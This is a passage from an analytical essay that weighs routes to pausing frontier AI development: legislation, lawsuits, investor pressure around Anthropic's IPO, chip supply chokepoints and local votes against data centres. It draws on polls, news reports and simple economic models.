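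Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that supporters commit to specific demands and may see any later change as betrayal, whereas good AI policy has to change with the technology. PauseAI's GPT-4 threshold, for example, is already outdated. A simple demand such as "pause" can stay the same when technical details change, but organisers would have more trouble if a pause were no longer the best available policy.

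### What voters say and what they turn out for

The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute, polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which suggests that the argument about China carries less weight with voters than with the president.

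Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative. In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including a majority of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. But *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, offered a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and 66% chose standards and 21% the ban. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. A politician could reasonably conclude from these results that voters prefer safety standards, with a pause as their second choice.

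The polls also differ on which voters are most worried. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The difference may come from the questions, but it matters to groups deciding whether to recruit on campuses.

Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October 2026 tested how many of these people would act. Activists rallied across 50 US cities and campuses to demand a freeze and federal rules. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people at the San Francisco rally. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at Purchase College, north of New York City. These reports give no reliable national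 total, but an average of 50 people at each of 50 places would have made 2,500. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* noted a similar gap, with only a little over 1,000 people committed to a march on Washington against superintelligence.

This is weak turnout for a view that most of the country holds. It doesn't prove that voters won't act, because walking out of work or class on a Tuesday is harder than voting, and Irreplaceable had launched only in August. The walkout also had a mixed message. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and Irreplaceable listed Food & Water Watch and Climate Defenders among its partners. A politician could satisfy much of that crowd with rules for data centres, without restricting frontier training.

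### What governments have done so far

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent US politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

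The bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly, covering AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If it was, the bill might have banned a product already on sale. Pause advocates may welcome that, but it would make the bill much harder to pass than a ban on hypothetical future systems.

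Congressional leaders have been reluctant to go anywhere near this far. When Sanders proposed a moratorium on AI data centres in March, some Democrats dismissed it as "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. The September bill could be attacked the same way, because its pause would bind US labs before any other country agreed to stop. Trump's opposition to slowing down makes the bill's prospects worse.

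Yet Trump's own administration had already shown how quickly a state can restrict a lab. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored less than three weeks later, on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that Washington now has a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal restricted access to finished models at one company but did not pause development, and the administration did not share pause advocates' aims. Still, it weakens the claim that governments can't move fast enough to restrain AI. Pause advocates lack a government that wants to use such powers on every lab and to keep using them.

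Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity. A court order could stop this work at all five companies without a vote in Congress. But it would not bind labs in China, and the plaintiffs would have to convince a judge that building a technology its makers call dangerous is an unfair business practice.

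## Pressing investors and the makers of AI chips

Labs can't build larger models without outside money and chips, so a campaign that cut off either would not need a chief executive's promise or a vote in Congress. But it would need investors to turn down companies they expect large returns from, or chipmakers to refuse their best customers.

### How the labs pay for their growth

Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but still made an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In its securities filing, Anthropic also disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes a further $150–175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion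 in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Shareholders supply some of the money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale. Together, the two sales would cover about 12% of the commitments. Anthropic has also borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic and also rent it computing.

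The commitments also make a pause more expensive. Contracts worth $213.8 billion carry conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which leaves more than $680 billion without them. If Anthropic stopped training bigger models, it would still owe that money and have to earn it from its existing models. Its investors therefore have a strong reason to oppose a pause.

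### The protests over Anthropic's share sale

Demonstrators gathered on both coasts on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The New York crowd, outside the Nasdaq exchange in Times Square, came mostly from climate, left-wing and community groups. Hendrix (2026) reported in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* that James Inniss of New York Communities for Change called Anthropic a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". Police arrested at least four people who tried to block the door.

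The group Stop Funding Billionaires, quoted in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), argues that because index funds buy every stock on a given list, they must buy Anthropic at whatever price the market sets once it joins the list. Early investors can sell to them, and if AI turns out to be a bubble, people saving for retirement would bear the loss. But some of the largest public pension plans also stood to profit from the sale, according to *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* (Hornstein).

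On the day of Anthropic's IPO, more than 100 people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters, mainly to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that dozens sat or stood in the doorway from about noon and that police arrested four of them, including Guido Reichstadter. *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, said governments should now forbid such dangerous technology. The protesters mostly used the share sale to get attention, and directed their demands at Anthropic and lawmakers rather than at the people buying the shares.

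The two crowds' concerns overlapped. Some New Yorkers carried "Freeze AI" signs, and some San Franciscans worried about a bubble. But protecting pensions and pausing AI require different things from investors. If pension funds stayed out and a foreign government's fund bought the shares instead, pensioners would be safer, but pause advocates would gain nothing because Anthropic would have just as much money.

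SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, made the most direct appeal to investors. On 21 October it asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of the banks handling Anthropic's IPO, to postpone it. On 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious. It had also asked Anthropic itself to wait because of safety concerns, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. The group's own page, *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions extinction in passing, but most of its argument concerns returns and weak governance.

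The sale went ahead anyway. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and they closed the first day at $97.17, so buyers were plentiful.

Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, wanted the US securities regulator to stop the sale to protect workers and retirees. Blocking it would have been a much bigger obstacle than a protest, but probably not a lasting one, because a company can raise money without listing. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*, OpenAI put off its own listing until 2027, with Altman citing safety, while it was in talks to raise money privately at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion.

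### What happens when some investors refuse

When an investor sells a share, the money comes from another investor, not from the company, so Anthropic keeps its $81.3 billion whoever holds its shares next year. But if a company needs to raise more money, divestment can hurt it by increasing its cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for funding it. If some people refuse to hold the shares, the rest must hold more of them and will want a higher return for the extra risk.

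Suppose ten equally rich investors each own a tenth of a lab and demand a 10% return, of which 1 percentage point compensates them for risks specific to that lab. If one refuses to invest, the other nine must each hold a ninth, or 11% more than before. In the standard model of how investors price risk, that 1 point rises to about 1.11 points. The invented numbers below show what this increase would cost each year on a sum the size of Anthropic's offering.

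| Share of investors who refuse | Return the others demand | Extra yearly cost on $81.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.11% | $0.09 billion |
| 50% | 11% | $0.8 billion |
| 90% | 19% | $7.3 billion |

The effect in the first row would barely matter to a lab with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Real divestment has probably had an even smaller effect. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, 2021) estimated that socially conscious investors were raising the cost of capital of the companies they shunned by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). It calculated that these investors would need to control more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise that cost by more than one percentage point. Other investors can easily replace those who divest because most shunned companies' shares behave much like the rest of the market.

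AI labs may be somewhat more exposed than the companies in that study, because they need enormous sums from a few big backers. If Amazon and Google refused to fund Anthropic or rent it computing, it would have trouble finding replacements of that size. But both companies also build competing models. Pressure on Anthropic's backers alone could also send the money to OpenAI, leaving one lab free to race, as in the two-lab example.

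### Shareholders who stay

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want a company to change should keep their shares and vote. Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, used this approach successfully in 2021, when it persuaded enough other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. But ExxonMobil went on expanding its oil production.

At Anthropic, outside shareholders can't win such a vote against the founders, who keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake, can appoint four of its seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Advocates who want the board to approve a pause would therefore do better to persuade the trustees than shareholders. That approach could still meet resistance, because all seven founders and a majority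 of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might unite against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each, though some surely have far less. Campaigners who count on staff to slow the company from inside are now asking them to risk that wealth as well as their jobs. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure, but new shareholders have much more reason to push for speed than for a halt.

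OpenAI's structure gives outside investors no more leverage. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but appoints and removes all the company's directors, and a committee of the foundation can block a model's release. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

Shareholder resolutions may have a better chance at some of the cloud providers. On 30 November SOC filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking each to disclose what its AI products earn and what they would need to earn to justify the spending. Investors might demand fewer data centres if the figures are poor, which would slow every lab that rents them, but good figures would encourage investors to support more building. SOC is not asking for a pause in any of the proposals, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes that let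 them defeat proposals they dislike.

### The chip supply chain

The chip supply chain looks more promising than investors as a target, because labs can raise money from many sources but only a few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced chips, including the most widely used AI chips, which Nvidia designs. Cloud providers and labs then install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, with the power and cooling to run them.

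PauseAI concludes that the entire AI industry would pause if any one of ASML, TSMC or Nvidia did. The claim is weakest for Nvidia. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses both Google's and Amazon's chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026) that Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of that capacity. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, OpenAI would suffer much more than Google.

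TSMC is a better candidate, since it also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design. Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but slowly. China has a separate supply chain, in which SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with older equipment. These chips are worse and scarcer than Nvidia's, but if only TSMC stopped making AI chips, only Chinese labs would have a growing supply.

**Chips already installed keep working.** Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s around the end of 2025, and that this total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that trend has continued, the total is now about 50 million, with 35 million added in 2026. The table shows what might follow if ASML or TSMC stopped today, in millions of H100 equivalents. It assumes that TSMC would maintain its 2026 output without new ASML machines, that nobody else would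 fill the gap, and that no chips would wear out.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 50 | 165 | 545 |
| ASML stops | 50 | 85 | 120 |
| TSMC stops | 50 | 50 | 50 |

So a halt at TSMC would deprive the labs of more than two-thirds of the computing they could otherwise expect in a year's time, but it would not make them pause. A lab running a tenth of today's chip stock for 100 days at 40% of top speed could perform about 1.7 × 10^28 operations, which is 1,700 times the training limit in PauseAI's 2024 proposal. And if training methods improved threefold a year, as in the treaty example, today's stock would do as much after one year as 150 million H100s can with current methods, and as much as 450 million after two.

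A chip halt would therefore buy time, perhaps a lot of it. An actual pause would also require control over existing data centres, through inspections like those in MIRI's draft treaty or a shutdown power like the one Alex Sobel proposed in the UK.

### Why chips lead back to governments

The companies have little reason to stop voluntarily. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from AI chips, and its directors owe a duty to shareholders, who would probably replace them or sue if they gave up that revenue. ASML and TSMC have other customers, but AI drives much of their growth. Like the labs, each company could also reason that its rivals would fill the gap.

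PauseAI's plan includes lobbying chipmakers, but pause groups seem to have done little of this. The nearest thing to a campaign against a chipmaker may be SOC Investment Group's 20 November letter to Nvidia's board, which called for changes in how the board works and had nothing to do with a pause.

Governments already restrict sales by chipmakers and their suppliers. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, under US pressure. Since October 2022 the US has limited which AI chips China can buy, and its rules also reach foreign manufacturers that use American technology. These controls show that a few governments could cut off the supply of AI chips. However, Washington has used them to stay ahead of China rather than to slow AI development everywhere, and it relaxes them when its priorities change. In December 2025 Trump agreed to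 let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

Smugglers can also get around partial controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Smuggling matters a great deal under current export controls, which let some countries buy the chips but not others. It would be less of a problem if factories stopped making the chips altogether.

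Campaigners who want to use the chip supply therefore still have to persuade governments, chiefly those of the US, the Netherlands and Taiwan. These are fewer governments than a worldwide treaty would need, and they already have the legal powers and staff. But the US would have to give up the lead that its present controls are meant to protect.

### Local votes against data centres

Ordinary voters have had more success against data centres, the last step in the chain. On 3 November 2026 they sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

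These votes restrict what developers can build, which no protest at a lab has done. They also apply to every company that wants the site, so they don't favour one lab over another. But developers can look for land in the next county or abroad, and nobody has shown how much computing the measures will prevent.

Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, so pause advocates can't claim most of the credit for the rejections. A developer that built its own clean power supply and recycled its water could win over many of these opponents without reducing the computing available to the labs.
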